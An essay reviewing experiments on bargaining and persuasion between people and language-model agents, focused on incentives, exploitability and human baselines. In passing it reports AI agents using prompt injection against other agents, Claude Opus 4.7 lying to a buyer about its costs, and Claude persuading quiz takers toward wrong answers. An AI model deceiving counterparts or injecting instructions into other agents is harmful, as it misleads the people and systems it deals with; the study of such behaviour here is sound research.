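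### Newer agents

Later models have been tested on bargaining many more times, but often without people. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 3,014 tasks that test whether a seller can keep track of what a buyer wants over a long negotiation. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers running on small models such as GPT-4.1-mini often revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for agents that then held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. The agents' tactics included prompt injection.

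Newer AI sellers can also mislead buyers. In one simulated negotiation in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 was selling a loaf of bread and could accept anything above $1.32. When the buyer, another model, offered $1.50, Claude replied that this barely covered the flour. The researchers could identify this as a lie because they had set both sides' reservation values. Nobody could have checked such a claim in the ChatGPT car study, where the seller was given no cost.

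Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Brave new procurement deals*, had people bargain with a chatbot that played the buyer. Business students in two experiments and professional negotiators in a third played suppliers. A chatbot instructed to compete won larger discounts and better payment terms than one instructed to collaborate, and finished sooner, though suppliers trusted it less. It is unclear from the abstract whether suppliers earned more for a better deal. If they did not, they might have given in to an unpleasant chatbot just to end the conversation.

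In two large studies from 2026, people's choices had real consequences, but they couldn't haggle. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an eBook that they would receive. The researchers secretly marked some books as sponsored. Participants chose a sponsored book 61.2 percent of the time when a chatbot promoted those books, compared with 22.4 percent when they used an ordinary search page. A real book is a better incentive than an imaginary car, but still a small one, since about two-thirds of participants took $1 instead when the researchers offered it. Many participants therefore had little to lose by choosing the wrong book, and the chatbot might have had less influence over a more expensive purchase.

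The stakes were higher for the shoppers in a trial of Javo, a sales agent, because they were spending their own money. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, reports that the trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites to shop with Javo or without an agent, and that revenue per visitor was 10 percent higher with Javo. Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo. A filter checked every price and discount against the site's own data before the customer saw it, so a customer could not have talked the agent into an unauthorized price. This may be the most sensible protection for a shop, but it means the trial did not test how well the model itself resists a determined haggler.

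Nibble's customers haggle and keep the money they save, so they have the incentive that the visitors in the car study lacked. But an outside researcher doesn't know how much the mattress was worth to each customer or how low the shop was prepared to go.

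## A paid laboratory test of GPT-5.4 in alternating offers

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, paid 78 people in a laboratory at the University of Osaka to divide 100 points with another participant or with GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. Unlike the visitors who haggled with ChatGPT over a car, these participants could earn real money, and the researchers knew what every deal was worth to both sides. But nobody could write messages, since every move was a number or a choice to accept or reject. The experiment can therefore measure how good a deal people get from an AI agent when they have a reason to try, but not whether they could persuade it to accept a deal that was worse for it.

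### The game and its self-interested solution

Each participant played ten rounds, and a random draw decided who moved first in each. The first player offered the second player some of the 100 points. The second player could accept it or make a counteroffer, and the first player could then accept the counteroffer or make a final offer. If the second player rejected the final offer, both got nothing.

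Each stage of delay reduced the first player's points to 60% of their previous value and the second player's to 40%. An even split was worth 50 points to each player in stage 1, but 30 to the first player and 20 to the second in stage 2.

Economists work out what two purely self-interested players would do by backward induction, which means solving the last stage first. In stage 3, the second player gets nothing by rejecting, so the first player can keep all 100 points. After two delays, these are worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. In stage 2, the second player therefore has to offer the first player at least 60 points, which are worth 60 × 0.6 = 36 after one delay. The second player keeps the other 40, which are worth 40 × 0.4 = 16. In stage 1, the first player therefore needs to offer only 16 points and can keep 84. An offer of 17 would make the second player strictly better off accepting.

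Fu and colleagues took this game from a 1989 experiment by Ochs and Roth, who found that people don't follow the self-interested solution. The new experiment compared three conditions, with 26 participants in each. In the human condition, participants bargained with each other. In the plain AI condition, they bargained with GPT-5.4, and the researchers told them that its points would not count towards anyone's pay. In the beneficiary condition, GPT-5.4's points could become another participant's pay.

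### What people offered and accepted

| | Human opponent | AI, points go to nobody | AI, points may pay a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Unfair opening offers that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Bargains that ended without a deal | 11 of 130 | 5 of 260 | 0 of 260 |
| Average points for people moving first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
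| Average points for people moving second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

Fu and colleagues call an offer unfair if it gives the responder fewer than 50 points. In their view, participants offered GPT-5.4 less because people care less about being fair to machines. This is probably part of the reason, since even splits were three times as common between people as with GPT-5.4. But a player who expected GPT-5.4 to settle for less would also offer it less, however much she cared about fairness. Participants facing the AI were slightly more likely to say afterwards that they had tried to find the lowest offer their opponent would accept.

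People accepted unfair offers from humans and from GPT-5.4 at nearly the same rate. However, people made a range of offers, while GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening moves. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when an AI offers 40 points, but provides almost no evidence about how they would respond to 20 or 30.

Rejecting an offer of 40 can never earn the second player more than accepting it, because even all 100 points in stage 2 would be worth only 40 to her. In the plain AI condition, people still rejected 18 of GPT-5.4's 130 opening offers, nearly all of which were 40. They then demanded about 81 points on average, worth 32 after the delay. These rejections look more like annoyance, curiosity or miscalculation than hard bargaining. If annoyance was the reason, some people will give up points to punish a machine even when nobody receives its earnings.

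### How strong the incentives were

The researchers paid participants 500 yen for taking part, plus 40 yen for each point earned in one randomly drawn round. Ten points in that round were worth 400 yen, about a sixth of the 2,324 yen that participants earned on average in an hour. Each round had a one-in-ten chance of being drawn, so ten points were worth an expected 40 yen when a participant made her choice. The 3.5-point difference between average offers to people and to the plain AI was worth an expected 14 yen.

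Participants had to answer eight questions about the rules correctly before starting, so they understood how to earn the money. One question asked when it would be rational to reject an offer of 20. That question may have encouraged people to think about money rather than fairness, although it should have affected all three conditions equally.

The beneficiary condition halved the stakes again. A second random draw decided whether a participant received her own points from the chosen round or the points that a GPT-5.4 agent in the same role had earned from someone else. Rejecting an offer of 40 points and ending with nothing therefore cost her an expected 80 yen, compared with 160 in the plain AI condition. In ultimatum games between people, rejections tend to be more common when they cost less, so the lower stakes should have produced more rejections, but there were 3 instead of 18. This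 makes the beneficiary effect more convincing, unless the lower stakes led bored participants to accept anything to finish sooner.

It is less clear what participants thought would happen to the AI's money. The researchers told each participant only that her own pay might depend on the points of an AI that had bargained with someone else. To avoid hinting at the behavior they hoped to see, they left her to infer that the AI she faced might be earning money for another participant. In a survey afterwards, 24 of the 26 participants said they had known this, but the question stated the link, which made it easy to say yes. Fifteen of the 26 said the rule had not influenced their decisions much.

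Some of the statistical tests also overstate the evidence. The 130 human responses to opening offers in each condition come from only 26 people, who each responded about five times, so a few stubborn people could account for most of the 18 rejections. The simplest test of the beneficiary effect treats every response as independent and gives a p-value below 0.001. A regression that allows for repeated choices by the same person gives about 0.02. The evidence for lower offers to GPT-5.4 is stronger, with a p-value of about 0.01 in the corresponding regression. Even that regression doesn't fully account for the dependence between responses in the human condition, where participants met one another repeatedly and one person's stinginess could affect how others played later.

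The finding that a beneficiary did not raise opening offers is also imprecise. The regression estimate is 0.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −3.0 to 3.5, so a beneficiary could have raised offers almost as much as a human opponent did.

Participants' responses also changed with experience. In both AI conditions, they accepted nearly all unfair offers in the later rounds, so most of the beneficiary effect must come from the first half of the experiment. The regression for the last five rounds gives a much larger beneficiary effect than the one for the first five, but such regressions can produce extreme estimates when one group rejects almost nothing. A customer who deals with a shop's agent only once is more like a participant in the first round than one in the tenth.

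### The most profitable offer to GPT-5.4

GPT-5.4 was instructed to earn as many points as possible, but the prompt did not specify what share it should get. Without an intended share, one way to measure exploitability is to compare the best result a person could get from the agent with what people actually got. This comparison is possible because Fu and colleagues separately collected 100 replies from GPT-5.4 to every opening offer from 0 to 100, as described in the study's appendix.

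When GPT-5.4 rejected an offer, it usually proposed 60 points for the human, worth 36 after the delay. The human can't do better by rejecting this proposal, since even all 100 points in stage 3 would be worth only 36. If GPT-5.4 accepts an offer of *x* with probability *p*, the human's expected earnings are therefore *p*(100 − *x*) + (1 − *p*) × 36.

| Opening offer | GPT-5.4 accepts | First player's points if it accepts | Expected points |
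|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 76 | 48.0 |
| 30 | 62% | 70 | 57.1 |
| 34 | 84% | 66 | 61.2 |
| 38 | 98% | 62 | 61.5 |
| 40 | nearly always | 60 | about 60 |
| 50 | nearly always | 50 | about 50 |

The best offer is somewhere between 34 and 38. With 100 replies per offer, chance alone could move the figure for 34 by about two points, so the data can't narrow the range to a single offer. The self-interested solution, an offer of 16, would do badly. GPT-5.4 very rarely accepted offers that low, so a player who made one would probably earn little more than 36.

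People's average offer of 38 was almost exactly right, but they earned only about 56 points when they moved first. Some offers were too high and others too low, and some people also earned less than 36 points after a rejection. By this measure, a player who knew how GPT-5.4 behaves could earn 5 or 6 points more than participants did, worth about 210 to 230 yen if the round counted.

The gap seems to have narrowed with practice. Opening offers fell by about 0.9 points a round across the three conditions. In one regression, the earnings of people who moved first against GPT-5.4 rose by about 0.7 points a round. On that trend, their shortfall from the best result shrank from about 8 points in the first round to about 2 in the last. People learned to exploit the agent without messages, advice from others or much money at stake.

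An important weakness of this measure is that it depends on how well both the people and the agent play. If every participant had offered 38, the gap would have been zero, even though GPT-5.4 would still have accepted much less than half. Researchers should therefore also report how much the best strategy earns in total. Here it earns about 61.5 points, 11.5 more than an even split but 22.5 less than the 84 a first player could keep against a purely self-interested opponent.

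The separate replies may also differ from GPT-5.4's behavior in the laboratory because the researchers asked the model to explain its choices when collecting those replies. In the laboratory, 97 percent of its opening offers were 40. When it also had to give reasons, the share fell to 75 percent, and 10 percent of its offers were 16. Asking for explanations might also have changed which offers it accepted. A cleaner estimate would use the same prompt as the laboratory sessions.

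### Why GPT-5.4's rejections cost it points

When GPT-5.4 rejected a person's opening offer, it proposed an average split of about 58 points for the person and 42 for itself. The delay reduced the value of its 42 points to about 17, so rejecting an offer of 30 would have lost it about 13 points, even if the person accepted the counteroffer immediately. Fu and colleagues found that in 40 of its 41 rejections, GPT-5.4's counteroffer was worth less to it after the delay than the offer it had rejected.

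GPT-5.4's counteroffers were reasonable, since backward induction recommends 60 in stage 2. Its mistake was rejecting earlier offers that were worth more than it could get from this counteroffer. To gain from rejecting 30, it would have had to keep more than 75 points in stage 2, since 75 × 0.4 = 30.

Still, a habit of rejecting low offers can be profitable if opponents know about it. If GPT-5.4 accepted anything from 17 points up, an informed opponent would offer 17 and keep 83. Given how GPT-5.4 actually behaved, the same opponent would do best to offer about 38. GPT-5.4 would then earn about 20 points more because it was willing to reject low offers at a loss. A shop whose customers share negotiating tips online might want such an agent.

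In the laboratory, however, GPT-5.4 probably benefited less from its rejections. People were already offering about 42 points in the first round, before they could have seen it reject an offer. Because it had no memory of earlier rounds, it also could not deliberately build a reputation with a particular participant.

GPT-5.4's explanations are not a reliable guide to its strategy. In an explanation that the researchers consider typical, it justified offering 40 points by claiming that a responder who rejected the offer could earn at most 16, in stage 3. It overlooked stage 2, where the responder could in principle earn 40.

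*How does AI distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found that other language models also give up a large share of the money when they propose a split, and an even larger share when the responder is human. Large offers may be sensible if people would reject lower ones. Because GPT-5.4 always offered 40, the test doesn't show whether it could have earned more by offering 35.

Telling a model that more money is at stake is not the same as paying a person more. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) asked ten models to divide sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Only one steadily offered a smaller share in the ultimatum game as the sum grew. Five did not consistently offer more when the other side could reject the split. To learn how higher pay affects human bargainers, researchers should raise the cash value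 of a point and leave the model's prompt unchanged, since changing the prompt too may alter both sides' behavior at once.

### Who receives the machine's money

A human beneficiary can change an agent's score. If GPT-5.4 always opens by offering 40 points, it keeps 60 whenever the person accepts. At the acceptance rates in the experiment, it would earn about 52 points per round from immediate deals in the plain AI condition and about 59 in the beneficiary condition. The agent's prompt was the same in both conditions, so a researcher who compared the scores without knowing who received the money might conclude that one agent was better at bargaining.

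Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, examined the instructions of 160 earlier experiments with machine partners. In 132, participants learned nothing about what happened to the machine's earnings, and a person received the money in only nine.

von Schenk and colleagues then ran a paid online experiment with 1,198 people, most of whom chose repeatedly between two ways of dividing money with a partner. Some were dictators, while others responded to an earlier move by their partner. The researchers paid each decision maker for one randomly drawn choice and varied what they told people about the partner's earnings.

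| Partner and recipient of the money | Generous option chosen |
|---|---|
| Human partner | 29.9% |
| Machine, money goes to an uninvolved participant | 24.3% |
| Machine, money goes to its programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine keeps the money | 13.4% |
| Machine, money goes to nobody | 9.4% |
| Machine, participants told nothing | 14.5% |

People who were ahead of a human partner would give up about 53 pence to raise the partner's earnings by £1. They would give up about 31 pence when the partner was a machine earning money for a person, and almost nothing when no person received the machine's earnings. People disliked falling behind a machine about as much as falling behind a person, whether or not a person received the machine's earnings.

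Leaving out this information therefore doesn't make an experiment neutral. Participants who knew nothing about the machine's earnings behaved much like those who knew that no person would get them. They may also have believed what suited them, since 42 percent said after making their choices that nobody received the money, compared with 18 percent of people who had only read the instructions. A researcher who wants to know how customers treat a company's agent should tell participants who gets the agent's earnings, and pay that person.

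The beneficiary made people more generous in this experiment but did not significantly raise opening offers to GPT-5.4. One possible reason is that a dictator's offer cannot be rejected. In Osaka, the most profitable offer was already about 38, so concern for a beneficiary would have had to push people above that amount. Fu and colleagues give a similar explanation, based on the first mover's strong position. Two simpler explanations are that participants had to work out for themselves that another person might benefit, and that the sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

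Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, likewise found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to forgo higher payoffs when an algorithm's earnings benefited a person. In an ultimatum game, people can forgo money by offering more or by rejecting an offer. But in Osaka, the beneficiary led responders to accept more offers and so keep more money. The beneficiary affected behavior in both experiments, but in different ways.

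It may also matter whether the beneficiary chose to use the AI. In Osaka, the beneficiary was another participant who happened to receive an AI's points. A shop chooses to use a bargaining agent, so customers may blame it for the agent's offers. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied social norms by paying people to guess how most others would judge various actions. Across two experiments with 2,658 people, they found that people consider it more appropriate to reject an offer from a language model acting for someone than the same offer from a human. The high acceptance rate in the beneficiary condition could therefore overstate how readily customers would accept offers from a shop's agent.

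### Other evidence on bargaining with machines

In *For What It's Worth*, Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) report an experiment with 480 participants in which responders in an extended ultimatum game could choose their opponents. Many chose a human over an autonomous AI, even when this cost them money. People who choose to talk to a shop's agent may therefore be unusually comfortable with AI. Assigning opponents at random, as in Osaka, makes the comparison between humans and AI fairer, but it includes people who would avoid the agent in real life.

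The evidence on anger is mixed. Osaka participants reported less anger and disappointment with GPT-5.4 than with human opponents. However, *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025) found that people in a 21-round ultimatum game felt worse about disadvantageous offers from an AI than about similar offers from a human, and rejected them more often. They were less likely to reject offers in their own favor when these came from the AI. GPT-5.4's almost constant offer of 40 may have been too mild to provoke the same reaction. Osaka responders could also make a counteroffer, which gave them another way to object.

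In a 2026 paper that Fu and colleagues summarize, Chen and Huang studied human retailers bargaining with suppliers run by language models over a wholesale price and a quantity. In most conditions, the results resembled established benchmarks for bargaining between people. The AI suppliers obtained higher wholesale prices and more of the surplus when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

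A retailer who buys ten cameras at 60 each and sells only five at 100 loses 100. If she bears that loss alone, the wholesale price affects both how much she can lose and how much she can gain. In the Osaka experiment, the worst possible result of a round was zero points. A study that never lets participants lose money on a deal could therefore miss a situation in which an AI supplier outbargains them.

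## People and models compared in a chip-trading game

In Osaka, people bargained directly with a model. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had people trade only with people and models only with models, in the same game with the same starting positions. This design can reveal differences in trading style, but not how an agent fares against a person.

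### The game and its maximum surplus

Three players each start with ten chips of every color in play. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For each other color, every player has a private value, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. The simplest version has green and red chips, and harder versions add blue and then purple. In each of three rounds, every player proposes one trade, offering some chips of one color for some of another. The other two privately accept or decline, and if both accept, a random draw decides who trades. Everyone sees all holdings and past trades, but not the other players' private values.

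In one example, a player offered nine blue chips for nine red ones. The player who accepted valued blue chips at 30 cents and red chips at 10, so she gained 9 × (30 − 10) cents, or $1.80. On the next turn, someone offered ten blue chips for ten red ones. That trade would have earned her $2.00, but she had only one red chip left.

Qian and colleagues compared each group's total gain with the largest gain a planner who knew everyone's values could achieve by reassigning the chips without making anyone worse off. Suppose three players each start with 10 red chips and value them at 10, 30 and 90 cents per chip. The planner gives all 30 red chips to the third player, for a total gain of 10 × 80 + 10 × 60 = 1,400 cents, and compensates the other two with green chips. A group that gains 840 cents by trading scores 60 percent. The players are limited to nine trades but the planner isn't, so even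 fully informed players might not reach the maximum.

This score measures how much value a group creates, not how well any member bargains, because the terms of a trade only affect how the traders split the gain.

### What participants earned

The researchers recruited 216 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each played two games in about half an hour and received $4 plus the surplus from one of them, for an average of $12.24. This gave people a reason to look for profitable trades. Participants had to complete comprehension checks, and the screen showed how each possible trade would change the value of their chips, so they could see how a trade might affect their pay.

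That average implies a bonus of $8.24, which seems too high for the gains from one game. The highest of three random values between 10 cents and $1 averages 77.5 cents, and a single value averages 55 cents. Moving all 30 chips of one color to whoever values them most creates about 30 × 22.5 cents = $6.75, or $2.25 per player. With one to three such colors in play, perfect trading would earn each player about $4.50 a game on average, and people achieved less than two-thirds of that. Either the bonus included something besides the gains from one game, or the values differed from the description. Participants earned real money, but it is unclear how much more they could earn by trading better.

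### Similar totals, different trades

The researchers then reran all 144 games with groups of AI agents. Two of the agents ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, language models from 2024 that newer ones have since surpassed. The third was a Bayesian agent, a conventional program written for this game. The last two columns of the table describe accepted proposals in the three-color game.

| Traders | Share of maximum surplus with 2, 3 and 4 colors | Proposer's average gain | Chips given per chip received |
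|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60%, 59%, 54% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 69%, 62%, 54% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42%, 42%, 37% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 74%, 80%, 73% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

Asking the language models to draft three proposals and pick the best made little difference. In the 2026 revision, Qian and colleagues describe rejection rates only in words. Players rejected the Bayesian agents' proposals often and people's proposals less often, while the language models usually accepted each other's.

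A Bayesian agent tracks which values the other players might have and how likely each one is. It assumes they will accept any trade that profits them, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain. For example, it would propose a trade that earns it $3 with a 40 percent chance of acceptance over one that earns it $1 with a 90 percent chance, because the expected gains are $1.20 and 90 cents. After each reply, it discards the values that the reply contradicts.

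This method explains both the high surplus and the frequent rejections. It also suits a group of Bayesian agents unusually well, because they accept any profitable trade. People sometimes reject profitable offers, as the ultimatum games showed, so the same program might do much worse with human partners.

Qian and colleagues found no significant difference in surplus between people and GPT-4o, but this doesn't establish that they performed equally well. Judging by the reported standard errors, GPT-4o's 9-point lead in the two-color game has a 95 percent interval of roughly −4 to 22 points. The four-color game gives better evidence of similar performance, with an interval of about −7 to 7 points.

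People tended to swap equal numbers of chips, which Qian and colleagues interpret as fairness. But players couldn't see how others valued the chips, and trading nine chips for nine can be very unequal in value. Equal numbers may just be easier to think about, a possibility the researchers acknowledge because participants didn't report more mental effort as the game became harder. The researchers interpret the same ratio as laziness in two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which offered one chip for one in about 90 percent of their proposals.

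The game can't measure exploitability because people and models never played each other, so neither tried to exploit the other. GPT-4o gave away almost two chips for each one it received. Among copies of itself, this generosity may do an agent little harm, since its partners are generous too. A person who noticed the habit could ask for more and give less in return. Qian and colleagues expect people to become more aggressive once they recognize such an agent, but only games that mix people and models, like the Osaka experiment, can test this. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) suggest running many negotiations between agents, then using smaller samples of people to find and correct the differences. Measuring exploitability this way would require a human sample that includes people with a strong reason to look for weaknesses.

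### What counts as an incentive for a model

Qian and colleagues paid people for their surplus, but could only instruct the language models to make as much money as possible and never propose a trade at a loss. In the two-color game, Gemini 1.5 Pro nevertheless lost an average of about 30 cents on its accepted proposals. If a person did this, the researchers might suspect boredom and raise the pay, but Gemini may have made arithmetic errors. The human participants' screen calculated the effect of a proposal before they sent it, whereas the models had to do this arithmetic themselves. The models' prompt included the resulting gain or loss only when they were replying to an offer.

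A model in a study receives no money, so the closest thing it has to an induced value is an instruction that defines what it should maximize and how it should count an impasse. The instructions in the ChatGPT car study conflicted, so they did not provide this. Promising the seller a commission would only have added another sentence to the model's prompt.

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a sentence makes a difference. It gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and solving small sudokus. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each of five prompts. One prompt mentioned neither money nor human participants. Two promised 50 cents for each correct answer, and two ruled out payment. In each of these pairs, one prompt also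 asked the model to act as a human participant.

| Prompt | No payment | 50 cents per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.1% correct | 68.6% correct |
| Acting as a human participant | 68.6% correct | 68.6% correct |

With the neutral prompt, the models answered 68.5 percent correctly. Each figure is based on 3,680 answers, so the promise is unlikely to have raised average accuracy by more than about three percentage points. Several p-values in the tables exceed one, which is impossible, but the raw figures support the same conclusion.

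Belotti and colleagues overstate their case when they explain the result by arguing that a model has no effort to adjust because every prompt sets off a fixed computation. Many of these models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they can write more or less of it. The researchers set models with adjustable reasoning to high effort and capped every response at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a promise of money had little room to make the models work harder. Comparing the length of their reasoning under different prompts would be a more direct test. The models also already scored 100 percent on the sums, so no incentive could have improved those answers.

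None of the tasks involved bargaining, where mentioning money might change which offers a model treats as reasonable without increasing its effort. But the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested in ultimatum games also showed little consistent response to larger sums. Researchers should probably treat promised money as part of the instructions and test its effect, rather than assume that it motivates a model as cash motivates a person.

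Paying people online for correct answers encourages them to try harder, but it also gives them a reason to ask a chatbot for help. In the experiment, at 25 cents per correct answer, every model would have earned a participant more than it cost to run. A participant using GPT-5.4 would have made a profit of $3.92 on 20 attempts at an average task. If participants used chatbots, the human baseline would partly measure another model. The chip traders played live, and the researchers could send attention checks and remove people who didn't respond. That makes cheating harder, but a participant could still consult a chatbot between turns.

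### A baseline borrowed from a paid experiment

New sessions with people are expensive, so researchers sometimes compare models with people from an earlier experiment. *LLM Rationalis?* compares four small GPT models with people who bargained over the price of a house in an experiment described in *Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023).

Heddaya and colleagues gave these participants strong incentives. The house was worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller. Participants received $10 for taking part, plus $1 for every $1,000 by which the price was better for them than their own valuation, up to $10 in each of two rounds. If they reached no deal, they earned no bonus. At a price of $230,000, each side earned a $5 bonus. Average pay was about $23.25 an hour.

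Even so, some people must have agreed to prices that earned them no bonus. In the round where people could exchange only numbers, agreed prices had a standard deviation of $10,400, but it could not have exceeded about $5,000 if every price had been between the two private values. When people could talk, the standard deviation fell to $3,100, the average price barely changed, and the share of people who reached a deal rose from 90 to 97 percent. A human baseline therefore depends on how people communicate as well as on what they earn.

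People and models negotiated under different conditions, although *LLM Rationalis?* describes the conditions as identical. In the round that allowed conversation, people talked over Zoom while the models exchanged text. Heddaya and colleagues also warned human participants that they would lose their earnings if they disclosed their private value or how their pay worked. People therefore had a financial reason to withhold information that the models often disclosed. A threat in the prompt might not have changed the models' behavior, but the comparison can't distinguish weak bargaining from a failure to follow an instruction.

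People typically settled at $230,000 when they could talk, while two of the four models settled at $225,000. Under the human pay rule, a price of $225,000 would have earned the seller nothing and the buyer the full $10. Because the same model played both roles, the low price shows that each of these two models was a weaker seller than buyer, but not how much a human buyer could have taken from it. Because the people were paid, the study is good evidence of how motivated people bargain with each other, but they had no reason to study a model's weaknesses.

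### Students who negotiated with GPT-5

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business students negotiate with each other and with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In one exercise, 23 pairs of students agreed on the terms of a job and achieved 87 percent of the maximum surplus on average. GPT-5 reached 96 percent when it negotiated with a copy of itself, while Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80 percent. As in the chip game, these totals are weak evidence of which negotiator would win the larger share in a given pairing.

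Two other exercises paired students with GPT-5. In the first, students sold a property to GPT-5, with $200,000 of surplus to divide, and GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of it on average. In the second, another job negotiation, students took an average of 53.8 percent of the surplus, with a 95 percent interval of 44.5 to 62.9 percent. Extra software tracked the discussion and planned GPT-5's tactics in some of the property negotiations and all of the job negotiations. The averages exclude the 7 of 89 property negotiations and 4 of 55 job negotiations that ended in an impasse, so they show how the two sides divided the surplus when they agreed, not what each earned across all negotiations.

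The students had no direct financial incentive to negotiate good terms, and their grades apparently didn't depend on the terms either. They earned course credit for taking part, but those who opted out could earn full credit by writing a reflection. The researchers promised to keep names separate from transcripts, so an instructor could not directly grade students on the prices they negotiated. Students did receive individual feedback and write an assignment analyzing their own performance, which may have motivated some of them, although they could do well on the assignment even if they had negotiated poor terms.

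The only cash incentive was a $200 lottery prize for completed deals. If there was one prize for the 82 students who sold the property, a deal was worth about $2.40 on average, whatever the price. A student who held out for a higher price risked losing her chance at the prize and gained no money if she succeeded, so the lottery was a poor incentive for a human baseline.

Zhu and colleagues defend their design by citing Camerer and Hogarth's finding that pay makes little difference to average behavior in bargaining. They add that training matters more, and that their students had just completed a course. Training does make the students a better baseline than untrained volunteers. But Camerer and Hogarth's finding is about performance pay, so it doesn't address a prize that rewards closing a deal on any terms.

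Better incentives would have had to raise the average price by more than $20,000 to eliminate GPT-5's advantage in the property sale. Pay rarely affects average bargaining outcomes that much, so part of the advantage would probably have remained. The claim that GPT-5 matches trained people at negotiating a job is less secure. The students were slightly ahead even though a better deal earned them nothing, and paying them by the point might have improved their results modestly, enough to give them a clear lead.

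## Persuasion when both sides are paid

The business students who negotiated with GPT-5 earned no more for a good price than for a bad one. By contrast, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, offered cash prizes both to human persuaders and to the people they tried to persuade. Participants discussed quiz questions rather than prices, so the experiment measures persuasiveness, not bargaining skill.

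### Ten questions and a persuader

In February 2025, 1,242 people in the United States took part online. Of these, 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 discussed each question by text with a human persuader, and 354 did so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since surpassed.

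Some questions tested general knowledge, such as whether Darwin's ship was the Beagle. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, and others asked about the near future, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher in two weeks. For each question, a random draw determined whether the persuader had to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

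Compliance is the share of questions on which quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for. For questions about the future, the researchers treated the recent trend as the right answer when measuring compliance, but waited for the actual outcome to measure accuracy.

| | Claude | Human persuaders | Quiz alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | |
| Compliance, persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | |
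| Compliance, persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | |
| Accuracy, persuader argued for the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
| Accuracy, persuader argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

Compliance overstates persuasive power because people working alone already chose the right answer 70 percent of the time. Comparing accuracy with the solo group's gives a better measure. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones, while human persuaders moved it by 7.8 points in each direction.

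The evidence for Claude's lead is stronger for wrong answers than for right ones. When the researchers dropped 12 questions that more than 90 percent of solo quiz takers had answered correctly, Claude's lead in compliance for right answers fell to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Quiz takers with a persuader had to spend at least two minutes on each question, whereas solo quiz takers could move on after 20 seconds. The extra thinking time may explain some of the improvement, but it doesn't explain why misled people did worse.

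### What the prizes were worth

Everyone received £5 for about 29 minutes. £10 prizes also went to the 50 most persuasive of the 354 persuaders, the 50 most accurate of the 708 quiz takers who had a persuader, and the 25 most accurate of the 180 who worked alone. The prize money averaged £1.41 per persuader, 71p per quiz taker with a persuader and £1.39 per solo quiz taker. The solo average was therefore about twice that of the quiz takers with a persuader, the group they were meant to be compared with.

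To judge whether the prizes satisfy dominance, suppose every quiz taker with a persuader has a 70 percent chance of getting each question right, close to the actual average. About 20 of the 708 would then score ten and about 86 would score nine, so roughly a third of those with nine would win the 30 remaining prizes. Getting one question right instead of wrong would raise a quiz taker's chance of a prize by about 8 percentage points, worth about 80p. If careful thought raised her chance of getting a question right from 60 to 80 percent, she would earn an expected 16p more for up to three minutes of work, or little more than £3 an hour if she used all three.

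The prizes gave weaker quiz takers even less reason to try. Someone with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly could expect to gain only about 7p from a right answer, because she would almost never reach the top 50. Splitting the same £500 equally among all right answers would have paid about 10p each, so the prizes gave weak quiz takers a slightly smaller incentive than a fixed rate would have, though they gave average quiz takers a larger one.

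A persuader's chance of winning a prize also depended heavily on luck. At the average human rates, someone assigned eight right answers and two wrong ones to argue for could expect to win about 7.5 questions, while someone assigned two right and eight wrong could expect about 4.5. The researchers ranked persuaders by raw compliance, so even a skilled persuader with a bad draw had little chance of a prize. Ranking persuaders separately on right and wrong answers would have fixed this.

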